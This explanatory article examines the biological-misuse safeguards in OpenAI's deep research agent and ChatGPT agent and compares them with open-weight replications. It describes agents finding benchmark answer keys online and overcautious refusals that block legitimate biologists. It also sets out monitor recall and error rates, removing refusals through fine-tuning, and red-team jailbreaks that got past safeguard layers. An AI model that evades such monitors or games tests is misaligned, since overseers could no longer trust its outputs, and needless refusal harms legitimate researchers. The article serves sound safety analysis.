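# Biological-risk safeguards in proprietary deep research agents and in open replications

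## What are deep research agents and their open replications?

A deep research agent is a language model that plans its research, searches the web, reads what it finds and combines many sources into a cited report, with little human direction. The best-known example is the "deep research" feature that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in February 2025. Perplexity, Alibaba and others offer similar products. An open replication is a publicly released system that does the same job. Its developers may publish the program code, the model's weights (the billions of numbers learned in training) or both, and anyone can then download, run and modify what they publish.

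Much of the life-science literature that such an agent can read is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge can serve legitimate research or harm. The concern is uplift, which is how much better a person performs a task with the AI system than with a stated alternative, such as a search engine. Every article the agent cites may already be public, but the agent adds compilation, which means finding, selecting and combining separately published information into one usable whole.

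OpenAI and other developers describe their safeguards and their tests for dangerous uplift in system cards, which are public reports on a model or product. One common safeguard is refusal, where the model is trained to decline a request or answer only in general terms. Another is a monitor, a separate system that checks prompts, tool calls or outputs and can block them or flag the account. A downloaded copy of the weights includes the refusal training but not the monitor, which runs on the company's servers.

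### The working loop

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. It reaches the web through a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, splits up the task and passes results between steps. When the model writes a search request in an agreed format, the scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), the Apodex Team's report on a current open agent, describes this process in mathematical notation. At step t, a workspace Wₜ holds the files, evidence and drafts so far. The model picks an action aₜ. The environment applies it to produce a new workspace, Wₜ₊₁ = T(Wₜ, aₜ), and returns an observation oₜ₊₁ that the model reads before it acts again. A budget can cap the turns, tool calls or tokens (the word fragments that a model processes).

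A user might ask a deep research agent whether strips of wildflowers along fields raise the number of wild bees, and whether the gain lasts. The agent first makes a plan, which might split the question into the effect on bee numbers, the effect on the number of species, and how long researchers followed the strips. It then uses a search tool, which returns titles, addresses and short extracts. The agent opens the promising results with another tool, which turns a web page or PDF into plain text.

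The agent revises its plan as it reads. Suppose a review article points out that many trials counted bees only on the flowers, and that a strip in bloom may simply draw bees away from nearby hedges. None of the original sub-questions can settle whether this happened, so the agent adds a search for studies that counted nests in the surrounding land and uses the review's reference list to find them. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) says the model learned this backtracking in training and that a run takes 5 to 30 minutes.

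Every page the agent opens takes up room in the model's input, which has a fixed size limit. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026), a published recipe for training search agents, notes that one run may involve hundreds of tool calls. When the input passes a length threshold, its scaffold has the model summarise the history and continue from the summary. For the bee question, a good summary would keep each study's counts, dates and address and drop the rest of the text.

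Finally, the agent writes the report and attaches a source to each claim. In the example, it would compare the short trials with the long ones and note where the nest counts disagree with the flower counts. Readers need to be most careful at this stage. At launch, OpenAI warned that its agent sometimes invented facts, could struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour, and often failed to convey how uncertain it was.

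A deep research agent's skill comes largely from training. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the company trained its agent with reinforcement learning on browsing tasks, using another model to grade the answers against known solutions or, for open-ended tasks, a rubric. An open replication that copies only the scaffold therefore leaves out this training.

### Which parts can be open

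An agent's scaffold, model weights, search service and hosting (the computers that run the model) can each be open or closed independently. Pang and colleagues published their weights and used an open scaffold called Hermes-agent, but their agent sends each query to Serper, an outside company that returns the top ten Google results, and fetches pages through Jina Reader, another outside service. According to Steel.dev, which keeps a leaderboard of web agents, Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K2.6 model but keeps the "Agent Swarm" workflow as a hosted product. Search can also run locally. In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had several models search a stored copy of the English Wikipedia, which is smaller than the live web and does not update.

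Pang and colleagues also show how much the weights contribute. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, a general model from Alibaba with 9 billion parameters, on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose short answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. In their scaffold, the model scored 18.3% before training on synthetic search tasks and 61.6% after. A model this small therefore does research poorly in an open scaffold without such training.

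Three combinations of these parts matter for biological misuse, because each leaves different safeguards in place.

Configuration A is an open scaffold that calls a proprietary model through its provider. The user controls the agent's loop, but every prompt passes through the provider's servers, so the model's refusals still apply and the provider can monitor the traffic. One example is *OpenSaC* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026), an open library that existing coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex, use to write small programs that combine many searches and page readings.

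Configuration B is an open scaffold with an open-weight model on the user's own hardware. No model provider sees the prompts, but the search company still receives the queries, and any refusals its developer trained into the model remain. Setup takes some skill and a suitable machine, though less of both than one might expect. The model card for Apodex's 35-billion-parameter agent, for example, includes ready-made commands for starting it locally. Moving from A to B does not require a new scaffold. *CORE* (2026), a study of search scaffolds, ran the same scaffolds with GPT-5.4 through an API (a provider's programming interface) and with two open models on the researchers' own graphics processors.

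Configuration C is configuration B with the model's refusals removed. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further, which can remove refusals. For their own tests, developers make a similar "helpful-only" model, which has had no refusal training. OpenAI's nearest equivalent here was a "pre-mitigation" deep research model, which the company used only for research and which lacked the launched version's additional safety training.

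### From OpenAI's launch to trained open agents

OpenAI launched deep research on 2 February 2025 for subscribers to its most expensive individual plan, with a limit of 100 queries a month. The agent ran on a version of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model optimised for browsing and data analysis. On GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that require browsing and other tools, it scored 67.36% with one attempt per question. It also scored 26.6%, using browsing and a Python tool, on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of over 3,000 expert-level questions. OpenAI's earlier o1 model had scored 9.1% on that exam.

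Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models, replied on 4 February with its post *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025). It had built a replica in about a day. The Tom's Guide article *ChatGPT's powerful 'Deep Research' upgrade got an open source replica* reports that the replica scored 55.15% on GAIA, compared with 9.7% for GPT-4 Turbo with no scaffold. The two scores may come from different models, so the gap does not show how much the tools alone contributed. The Decoder's *Hugging Face works to replicate OpenAI's Deep Research capabilities* lists other open versions from the developers dzhng and assafelovic and the company Jina AI.

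Hugging Face let users choose the language model. It had reproduced the scaffold in a day, but OpenAI's training on browsing tasks was much harder to copy. Later in 2025, open developers began to do that kind of training themselves. Alibaba released Tongyi DeepResearch, and McConnon reported for IBM in *Deep research on a dime* that it rose to the top of Hugging Face's list of most-downloaded models. The model has 30.5 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion of them for each token, which keeps it cheap to run. According to *CORE*, it was trained on synthetic data for extended reasoning and information seeking. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) followed with DR Tulu, an open model trained to write long reports with citations.

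These trained agents still trailed OpenAI's. In November 2025, Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, a collection of benchmark results, listed Tongyi DeepResearch at 43.4% and OpenAI's deep research at 51.5%. The best open agent in that range, MiroThinker with 72 billion parameters, scored 47.1%, and OpenAI's newer ChatGPT agent scored 68.9%.

### How near open agents come in late 2026

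Less than a year later, the gap on BrowseComp has almost closed. The table's 2026 figures come from Steel.dev, as checked in October, except the one for Glasseeker-9B, the small agent by Pang and colleagues. The last row gives Wizwand's figure for OpenAI's original product.

| System | Weights | Total parameters | BrowseComp (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra (four parallel agents) | closed | undisclosed | 92.2 |
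| GPT-6 Astra | closed | undisclosed | 91.5 |
| Kimi K3 | open | 2.8 trillion | 91.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | closed | undisclosed | 90.8 |
| AREX-2 | open | 27 billion | 84.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | open | 1.6 trillion | 83.4 |
| Glasseeker-9B | open | 9 billion | 61.6 |
| OpenAI deep research (2025) | closed | undisclosed | 51.5 |

Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, leads the open models, but few people could run it in configuration B. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory, which requires a cluster of servers. AREX-2 is more relevant to a private user. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence built it from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and released both the weights and the scaffold. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 54 gigabytes, so they fit on a single large data-centre GPU. A person with such a GPU can run an agent that scores over 30 points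 higher on this benchmark than the product described in OpenAI's deep research system card. Runs may be slow, since AREX-2 was allowed up to 1,500 turns when it was scored.

According to *AREX-2* (2026), the developers added verifiable tasks such as machine-learning engineering and algorithmic programming to the model's training, but no new search tasks. The model still scored higher on browsing than their previous 122-billion-parameter model, which had reached 82.5%. If that finding holds up, open models may get better at research even when their developers are working on something else.

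The BrowseComp figures are somewhat unreliable. Developers report most of them for their own systems, using different tools and budgets. Some agents also find the benchmark's answers on the web. When Pang and colleagues blocked the sites that host the answers, one open agent, Agents-A1, fell from 63.4% to 58.3%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost only half a point. Memory also inflates scores. GPT-5.5, a proprietary model, answered up to 28% of the questions without searching, compared with an average of 1.5% for a group of open models built on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Some claims of parity are too strong. *Glasseek* claims in its abstract that its 9B agent beats frontier proprietary agents on almost all benchmarks, but in the paper's results three of the four proprietary models score higher on BrowseComp, and all four have since had successors or stronger rivals.

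BrowseComp also requires one short answer, whereas a deep research agent writes a report. For DRBench Pro, which is closer to that work, Huang and colleagues derived 144 research questions from the link structure of Wikipedia, with 44,102 hidden criteria, or about 300 per question. Each report receives a breadth score B for the number of research directions it covers and a depth score D for how far it follows chains of related facts. Its overall coverage is √(B × D), so a high score on one only partly offsets a low score on the other. Claude Opus 5 averaged 57.0%, OpenAI's o3 Deep Research 49.5%, and the best open-weight models tested, GLM 5.2 and MiniMax M3, 45.3% each.

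That puts the open models about 4 points behind OpenAI's dedicated research agent and 12 behind the leader. The true gap may be larger, because the open models searched the stored copy of Wikipedia, from which Huang and colleagues had drawn their criteria, while the proprietary systems used their own web search. Qwen3.8 Max, which was tested both ways, scored 36.5% with its built-in search and 47.9% in the Wikipedia framework. The gap could also be smaller, because the main comparison left out the strongest open agents, Kimi K3 and AREX-2.

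An agent must also understand the pages it finds, and open models trail more clearly at this. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks language models, found that the three leading open-weight models scored 4 to 12% on a test of research-level physics, while GPT-5.5 scored 27%. Kimi K3, released later, narrowed some of these gaps. Even so, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs Kimi K3* gives Astra 53 points and Kimi K3 44 on the firm's general intelligence index, although their BrowseComp scores differ by only 0.3 percentage points.

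## How do developers test a research agent for biological risk?

A research agent may give no help with a biological weapon because it lacks the knowledge or because it was trained to refuse. Developers need to know which, since a clever prompt can get past a refusal, and someone who downloads a model can train the refusal away. For its February 2025 system card, OpenAI therefore tested both the pre-mitigation model and the post-mitigation version that customers received.

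OpenAI also tested the model with and without browsing, which helps separate what it already knew from what it could find on the web. OpenAI adjusted prompts and scaffolds to get the best performance, but called the scores a lower bound because longer runs, more training or a better scaffold might raise them.

### The six biology tests

The test closest to actual misuse consists of long-form questions about creating a biological threat. OpenAI wrote the questions and their rubrics with Gryphon Scientific, a firm that had worked with dangerous biological agents in national security settings. The questions cover five stages, from the first idea to release, and test whether a model can supply sensitive information and plan accurately. A version of OpenAI's earlier o1-preview model marked the answers, and OpenAI compared its marking with a biosecurity expert's.

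Without browsing, the pre-mitigation model scored above 20% at every stage. The post-mitigation model reliably refused and scored 0% on the physical steps. OpenAI concluded that models without safety training seemed able to synthesise this kind of information, and that the test was close to saturation, the point at which its scores no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones.

Three other tests cover laboratory troubleshooting. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, supplied 350 virology questions that combine text and images. For ProtocolQA, OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions from a dataset by the research organisation FutureHouse and removed the answer options. In each question, the agent is given a common published protocol with a serious error deliberately added, along with a description of what happens when someone follows it, and must supply the correction. For example,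 a recipe for copying DNA might include one wrong temperature and so produce no DNA. BioLP-Bench is a similar published benchmark, with 800 questions drawn from 11 protocols.

The fifth test covers tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that text captures poorly. Gryphon Scientific and OpenAI wrote questions that anyone outside the field should be unable to answer. Some require knowing the researchers involved or tracking down a paper's authors, and others require having tried the protocol. Because the questions are multiple-choice, the test can show only whether a model knows what experienced people know, not whether someone reading its answers could do the work.

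The last test, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), is a published set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. OpenAI used the 1,520 questions on biology.

The table shows results for the five tests other than the long-form questions. The human average for virology comes from OpenAI's later cards, which use the same 350 questions.

| Test | Format | Human baseline | Deep research with browsing | Gain from browsing |
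|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | multiple choice | 40% (average) | 62% before safety training, 55% after | some |
| ProtocolQA | short answer | 54% (expert consensus), 42% (median expert) | 28% | 1 point |
| BioLP-Bench | short answer | 38.4% (experts) | above the experts | 2 points |
| Tacit knowledge | multiple choice | 80% (expert consensus), 63% (80th-percentile PhD) | 72% | 4 points |
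| WMDP biology | multiple choice | none given | 90% | 3 points |

Deep research did better than most PhD scientists on a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, but it solved little more than a quarter of the ProtocolQA problems, compared with 42% for the median scientist. The format may explain part of the difference, since only the tacit knowledge test lists the correct answer among a set of options. It cannot explain all of it, because the model also beat the experts on BioLP-Bench, which has no answer options either.

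Safety training reduced the long-form score to zero on the physical steps, but it lowered the virology troubleshooting score by only 7 points and left the WMDP score at 90%. The launched model refused openly dangerous requests but still provided most laboratory knowledge. A product for biologists would hardly work without it, but a low score on the long-form questions therefore doesn't show that a model lacks virology knowledge.

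The gains from browsing are small enough that some may be noise. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so one percentage point is about one question. If those questions were a random sample of protocol problems, the standard error of a 28% score would be √(0.28 × 0.72 / 108), or about 4.3 percentage points. OpenAI's confidence intervals measure how much the model varies between attempts at the same question. They don't include the variation that comes from which questions were chosen for the test, and OpenAI warns that they can be too narrow.

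OpenAI also asked biosecurity experts from Signature Science, an organisation that works on national security and the life sciences, to try to design new threats with the pre-mitigation model. They found that o1 was good at gathering relevant knowledge, and that deep research could also connect separate sources and apply their ideas in a new way. None of deep research's answers was both novel and technically feasible, and none of the 31 design scenarios reached a high or critical level of risk.

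### What the "Medium" rating meant

OpenAI rated deep research "Medium" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats on the four-level scale in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's first policy on catastrophic risks. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, decided on the rating. It used test scores as "indicators", and no score set the level automatically.

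OpenAI's updated *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), published two months after the deep research card, kept only the two upper levels of the scale.

| Level | 2023 definition (CBRN) | 2025 definition (biological and chemical) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The model's information is about as useful as textbooks and search engines. | none |
| Medium | The model gives existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat. | none |
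| High | The model enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or gives anyone with basic training in a relevant field enough help to create a threat. | The model gives novices meaningful help, compared with unlimited use of the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a known threat. |
| Critical | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or anyone at all to create a known one, or can complete the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human. | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or can complete the whole process for a regulated or novel biological threat with equipment and no human. |

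OpenAI judged that deep research met its definition of Medium risk because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. The company added that several tests showed its models to be "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". That ability would meet the definition of High risk, and OpenAI expected its models to reach that level soon. A separate group of experts with access to both versions judged that deep research would not fully enable the average novice to create such a threat.

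Under its 2023 policy, OpenAI could release a model only if it rated Medium or lower after mitigation. The 2025 policy allows the release of a model rated High once safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. It therefore assesses what the model can do separately from how well the safeguards work, whereas the older "post-mitigation" rating combined the two.

In the 2025 definition, "novice" means anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. The baseline for comparison is 2021, when search engines existed but ChatGPT did not. Keeping the baseline fixed prevents the threshold from rising as free tools improve. But a model can then count as High without adding much to what the same novice could download today, and the comparison with today's downloads is the one that matters for judging open agents.

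OpenAI published deep research's risk rating before the evidence for it. On 3 February 2025, the day after the product went on sale, OpenAI added a note to its announcement saying that the early version of o3 behind it was Medium risk and that a system card would follow when the cheaper Plus plan got access. The system card and Plus access both came on 25 February. OpenAI says it finished its safety testing and governance reviews before the launch and used the time before the wider release to test selected risks further. But for more than three weeks, paying customers could use the agent while outside researchers had only the rating and none of the biology scores.

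### When the agent finds the answer key

Some agents found BrowseComp's answers online while taking the test, and an agent that does this on a safety test can also inflate its score. OpenAI calls this contamination. Developers have long tried to keep test questions out of a model's training data, but when the agent has a browser, they must also keep the answers off the public web.

OpenAI's clearest measurements come from cybersecurity. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and recover hidden text. With up to 12 attempts, deep research solved 70% of the professional-level exercises with browsing and 47% without it, so web access seemed to have made it much better at hacking.

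OpenAI then read the runs and found many in which the model had come across a published solution, and sometimes the hidden text itself. It removed those runs and recalculated the success rate for single attempts. The professional score fell from 29.6% to 17.7%, the university-level score from 56.8% to 39%, and the high-school score from 62.9% to 59.1%. The new scores were within the margin of error of those without browsing, so most of the apparent gain came from looking up solutions.

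A biology score changed in the same way. OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini appeared in April 2025, although its web page is dated March 2024. The card reported that a "helpful-only" o3 with browsing was the only model to beat the median expert on ProtocolQA, scoring 43% against the expert's 42%. By July, OpenAI had removed more contaminated runs or material, the o3 score had dropped, and every model was again below the median expert.

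Developers can block sites that hold the test answers, as OpenAI did at launch for GAIA. They can also estimate the effect of contamination with a classifier that flags contaminated runs, or write new questions and never publish them. OpenAI says the virology and tacit-knowledge questions are uncontaminated because their answers are not online. Its later system cards left browsing models out of some charts, which keeps the comparison between models fair but gives readers less information about the agent people use.

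### Is looking things up the dangerous part?

Removing answers that the agent looked up makes sense when a test is meant to measure reasoning. But a person who wants to misuse a research agent does not care whether it reasoned its way to an answer or found it in a 1994 thesis. If the danger lies in compiling information, the test should also measure the agent's ability to search.

In its 2023 definitions, OpenAI rates a model Low if it is about as useful as a search engine. One reason OpenAI gives for a Medium rating is that a model may let users learn critical information faster than existing resources do. An agent could therefore reach Medium even if every fact it produced was already online.

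A score that depends on finding the benchmark's answer key overstates the risk, because the key is useless outside the benchmark. But removing runs that relied on a research article explaining why a protocol fails would understate the risk, because a real user could find the same article. In the virology test, OpenAI kept the gain from browsing because the model had found useful information but not the answers to the questions.

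Biology also differs from hacking in how useful published work is to an attacker. A published solution to an old hacking exercise gives little help against a new target, so OpenAI had good reason to remove those runs. The High threshold for biology concerns *known* threats, which generally have a scientific literature, so finding and using earlier work is much closer to the real task. A filter designed for hacking exercises could therefore remove the behaviour that a biology test should measure.

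The small browsing gains in the table are therefore weak evidence that search adds little danger. Most of the tests cover a single fault in a single procedure. Compilation instead involves deciding which conflicting sources to trust, noticing that a step is missing, and fitting together results from different laboratories. A model could gain one point from browsing on ProtocolQA and far more on a task that required 30 papers.

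The long-form questions come closer to that work, but the results don't show how much search contributes. Deep research passed 20% at every stage without browsing, so it could already assemble some of the material from memory. In July, OpenAI reported that o3 and its successor agent also passed 20% at every stage with browsing. Both results give only minimum scores, so comparing them doesn't measure any gain from browsing.

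A better test would use long, open-ended tasks whose solutions have to be assembled from pieces scattered online. The developer would run the same model with and without search, and give the same tasks and the same amount of time to people using an ordinary search engine. Harmless subjects could replace dangerous ones, as long as their literature was equally scattered.

How much an agent gains from browsing also depends on how well it uses what it finds. On the tacit-knowledge test in the April card, browsing added 7 points for the launch version of o3 and nothing for o4-mini, a smaller model from the same family. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, but the result suggests that connecting a small open model to a search engine may not be enough to make it dangerous.

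### How ChatGPT agent reached "High"

The April system card was the first under the new framework. OpenAI placed o3 and o4-mini below High but repeated that its models were close to that level. It said that helping experts posed limited risk because they already know so much. Three months later, it reached a different conclusion about a product built from similar components.

ChatGPT agent combined deep research with a visual browser that could click through websites and a terminal that could run code. OpenAI treated the launch as High for biological and chemical risk in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card*, published on 17 July 2025. It defined that level as being able to meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, but wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could do this.

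The test scores alone would not have required the decision. The helpful-only agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting. It scored highest among the models on ProtocolQA but below the median expert, and it scored below the experts' consensus on tacit knowledge. Signature Science found that the agent could effectively synthesise published work on creating and modifying threats, but saw no significant uplift in designing threats that were new, feasible and dangerous.

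The outside testers gave more cause for concern. SecureBio found that the agent performed about as well as o3, except on tasks that reward retrieving and analysing several sources, where it did better. Most of the standard tests barely measure the search abilities those tasks require. Experts whom OpenAI invited to try the agent thought it could give substantial uplift to people with laboratory experience.

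OpenAI justified the rating by arguing that small improvements could together take a model past the threshold, even if each might look minor by itself. Its previous models were already close to the threshold, and the new one was slightly better. This is a reasonable way to handle a vague threshold and noisy tests, because a developer that compares each model only with the one before may never find an increase large enough to show that the threshold has been crossed.

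OpenAI applied the "High" label to ChatGPT agent as a precaution while the risk was uncertain, not because it had found that novices could succeed with the agent's help. The label meant stronger safeguards, which the 2025 framework requires before a High model goes on sale. An open agent that matches ChatGPT agent's biology scores would therefore deserve the same caution, but matching scores would not prove that it can help a novice create a weapon.

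### A card describes one model, and the product changes

OpenAI has changed deep research several times since it published the card. In April 2025 it added a cheaper version, based on a form of o4-mini, that took over when a user reached the full version's limit. In July it offered the visual browser through ChatGPT agent and kept the original feature in the menu, so users could choose between an agent that OpenAI treated as High and one that it had rated Medium on the older scale.

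In February 2026, OpenAI also changed deep research's underlying model from o3 and o4-mini to GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2*. Users could now connect deep research to other applications and restrict its searches to sites they trust. At launch, the agent could read only the open web and files users uploaded. A connection to a subscription database could give it literature it could not reach when OpenAI measured the effect of browsing.

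The 2025 scores therefore describe an earlier product. Assessing how the current one performs on biology requires knowing which model it uses. OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists the models for ordinary chat on each subscription plan, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but does not name the one behind deep research. For GPT-5.6, the page mentions trained-in protections and real-time checks, and says the system may refuse some higher-risk biological requests or check them further.

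Even a current card for the right model would be incomplete if it tested the model without the product's search tools. The February 2025 card is unusually informative because it reports several biology tests for the same agent with and without browsing. It is also the more useful card to compare with open replications, many of which set out to copy that version of the product.

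## What stops misuse of a proprietary research agent after release?

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High risk for biology, which committed the company to having stronger safeguards before launch. The agent's system card describes these safeguards, from model training to user bans, and gives test scores for the main ones.

OpenAI considered two kinds of attacker: a novice who wants to obtain or make a known biological threat, and an expert who wants help to make or modify one. With outside biosecurity specialists, the company mapped the steps an attacker might take with a known respiratory virus. It then marked the essential steps where AI would help most. It concluded that an attacker would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months. Much of the safeguards' design depends on this estimate, because one harmful answer does limited damage if OpenAI notices the attacker before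 they have collected the rest of the information they need.

### Three classes of biological content

OpenAI sorts biological content into three classes. It uses them both to train the model and to run the monitors.

| Class | What it covers | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | help with steps that belong to weapons work and are unlikely to have any legitimate use | refuse |
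| High-risk dual use | help that gives real uplift in designing, modifying, growing, stabilising or deploying a self-replicating biological agent, even for a vaccine or a medicine | give no detailed, actionable help |
| Low-risk dual use | general explanations that would not directly enable anyone to do laboratory work | explain in general terms |

The class depends on the content, whoever asks for it. A doctoral student on a vaccine project might ask ChatGPT agent to search the literature and write a detailed protocol for growing a virus. Her purpose is good, but the protocol could help an attacker just as much, so it belongs in the high-risk class. The model's training should lead it to explain in general terms how laboratories do this and leave out the details she would need at the bench. In its tests, OpenAI counts both such general answers and refusals as safe.

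### Checks while the agent works

Training sometimes fails, so OpenAI also checks all ChatGPT agent traffic automatically, in two stages. A fast classifier first flags text about biology. A reasoning model then determines which class the flagged response falls into and whether the user may see it. Running the reasoning model only on biological text presumably keeps the cost down.

Safety checks cover the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer. Checking tool calls is important because, even if the user's request is one vague sentence, the agent's long series of search queries can reveal what it is collecting before it writes any of the report.

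One gap is the progress display, where users can watch a summary of the agent's reasoning while it works. OpenAI acknowledges that forbidden material could appear there briefly even if the system later blocks the final answer, but it expects such fragments to contain too little detail to do much harm.

In addition to the automatic checks, OpenAI scans conversations for signs that someone is trying to create a biological threat, and human reviewers, including biothreat experts, examine suspicious accounts. They can ban the user, look for the same person returning under another account and, in extreme cases, inform the police.

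A separate team fixes weaknesses found after launch. It focuses on universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that each get past the safeguards on many different questions. The team looks for these on social media and in OpenAI's own traffic. It also receives them through a bug bounty, which rewards approved outside researchers for finding one method that works on a series of biology questions. When a report arrives, the team reproduces the attack, finds out why the monitors missed it, updates the monitors and decides whether the model needs retraining.

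OpenAI also has to protect the model from theft, especially the helpful-only version, because anyone who stole that version would face none of these safeguards.

Some of these safeguards were in place before ChatGPT agent. For the launch of deep research in February 2025, OpenAI listed an input filter, the removal of harmful material from the training data, monitoring for CBRN threats and classifiers for content moderation. It had also used deliberative alignment, which trains a reasoning model to apply written safety policies. But the February card gave no accuracy figures for the CBRN monitoring, and the blocklist added for deep research was meant to protect personal data. Only the July card included the three classes, the two-stage design and scores for each stage.

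### How well each layer worked

The two monitors are scored on recall and precision. Recall is the share of relevant items that a monitor catches, and precision is the share of the items it flags that are relevant. A monitor that flagged everything would have perfect recall and very poor precision.

| Layer | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | hard prompts from testers with biosafety-relevant PhDs | 0.879 safe responses |
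| Safety training | filtered prompts that resemble real traffic, mostly dual-use and weaponization | 0.969 safe responses |
| Topic classifier | a sample representing ordinary traffic | recall 0.960, precision 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | difficult cases labelled by biology experts | recall 0.838, precision 0.647 |

Training had improved since o4-mini, which OpenAI did not rate High and which responded safely to 77.9% of the experts' prompts and 90.5% of the filtered ones. ChatGPT agent's training still failed on 12.1% of the experts' prompts, and in those cases protection depended on the monitors.

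A rough calculation shows how the layers might combine. The reasoning monitor sees only what the topic classifier passes on, so the pair catches a dangerous response only if both work. Their joint recall would be 0.960 × 0.838, or about 80%, which is lower than the recall of either one alone. If the two monitors failed independently of the training and of each other, the share of expert prompts that produced an unsafe answer and got it to the user would be:

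0.121 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 0.024

That is about 2.4%, or one prompt in 42. The same calculation gives 0.6% for the filtered prompts, where training failed 3.1% of the time.

Both figures are calculated rather than measured on the real system, and the three numbers in the calculation come from three different test sets. OpenAI measured the topic classifier on ordinary traffic, where few people disguise their subject, so its recall against a careful attacker could be lower. The reasoning monitor may do better in practice than in testing, because its test included jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version of it.

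The assumption of independence is probably wrong too. A prompt that disguises its purpose well enough to mislead the model may mislead a monitor for the same reason. The published scores are compatible with any figure from zero, if the monitors catch every prompt that gets past the training, to 12.1%, if they catch none of them.

An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 2.4% chance of success, 29 attempts give about an even chance of at least one success. The bans matter because each failed attempt gives reviewers another chance to notice the attacker. A single success means that the user saw one response that OpenAI's policy forbids, which is still far from having a weapon.

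### What the safeguards cost biologists

OpenAI chose to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible, even if that meant sometimes blocking safe ones. It set the topic classifier to catch at least 95% of biological content, and at that setting 26% of what the classifier flagged had nothing to do with biology. These mistakes do little harm, because a flag at this stage only sends the text for a second check.

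A mistake by the reasoning monitor is more serious because it can block an answer. In the test, 35% of the monitor's flags were wrong, or roughly one acceptable item flagged for every two dangerous ones. OpenAI had filled the test with borderline cases, so the monitor should make fewer mistakes on ordinary questions, such as one about cell division.

Precision also depends on how common dangerous requests are, and they are presumably much rarer in real traffic than in the test. Suppose one biology exchange in 1,000 is dangerous and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the rest. (Neither rate comes from OpenAI.) Out of 100,000 exchanges, it would catch about 84 of the 100 dangerous ones and wrongly flag 999 others, so 92% of its flags would be mistakes. A monitor with a low error rate can therefore still inconvenience many more scientists than attackers.

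The precision score also leaves out some of the harm that blocking does. If the monitor blocks the doctoral student's virus protocol, the test counts the decision as correct because the protocol is in the high-risk class, but she still doesn't get the help she needs for her vaccine. Making the monitor more accurate wouldn't solve her problem, because it classifies content and her case depends on who she is.

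ChatGPT agent's own caution is another safeguard. Expert testers reported 25 cases in which the model seemed too cautious about safe biology. OpenAI says its policy errs on the conservative side where experts disagree about what to restrict.

This trade-off may be smaller in later models. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. That comparison covers difficult requests in general, so the improvement for biologists could be larger or smaller.

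### How testers got through

Before launch, OpenAI asked several groups to attack ChatGPT agent's biological safeguards, and some of them succeeded. One exercise involved 16 people with biosafety-relevant PhDs who had tested OpenAI's earlier models. Each chose a scoring sheet based on a route to a weapon and tried to get the highest score they could from a pre-release version.

The testers sent in 179 submissions. They considered 110 of them unsafe and the other 69 safe but worth a closer look. When OpenAI had the submissions scored, 16 exceeded its internal threshold for biological risk. That is about 9% of submissions, but not the rate at which attacks succeed, because testers did not submit every conversation they had. OpenAI says it either fixed the problem behind each of the 16 or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. It doesn't say how many fell into each group, so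 the number of real breaches could be well below 16.

The UK government's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing and repair, and OpenAI patched all seven. The institute began testing with o3 and an older set of safeguards, and the attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI let the institute read the monitors' reasoning and the text of the content policy, which an ordinary attacker would not have.

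FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing ChatGPT agent. It found three weaknesses that let it bypass some layers of safeguards but not all. It also warned that the safeguards rely heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, so an attacker who defeated that monitoring might defeat much of the rest. Still, FAR.AI judged ChatGPT agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than the other models it had tested comparably.

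These results are good evidence that the final version was harder to break than the early ones, but weaker evidence about attacks that nobody has found yet. Forty hours is also short compared with the weeks or months that OpenAI expects a real attacker to spend. The company accepts that someone may discover a new universal jailbreak after launch. It considers the remaining risk low enough because such attacks are hard to find, people who look for them may lose their accounts, and it expects to repair the weakness quickly once the attack becomes public. An attacker who kept the method secret would avoid that repair unless OpenAI's monitoring detected it.

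OpenAI also tested the bans. It sent two days of the testers' traffic through its normal review process, which queued every active tester for human review, and staff then banned all the accounts. The test was fairly easy because the testers were trying to extract dangerous material as fast as possible. A patient attacker might ask one suspicious question a week among many ordinary ones.

### Harmless pieces

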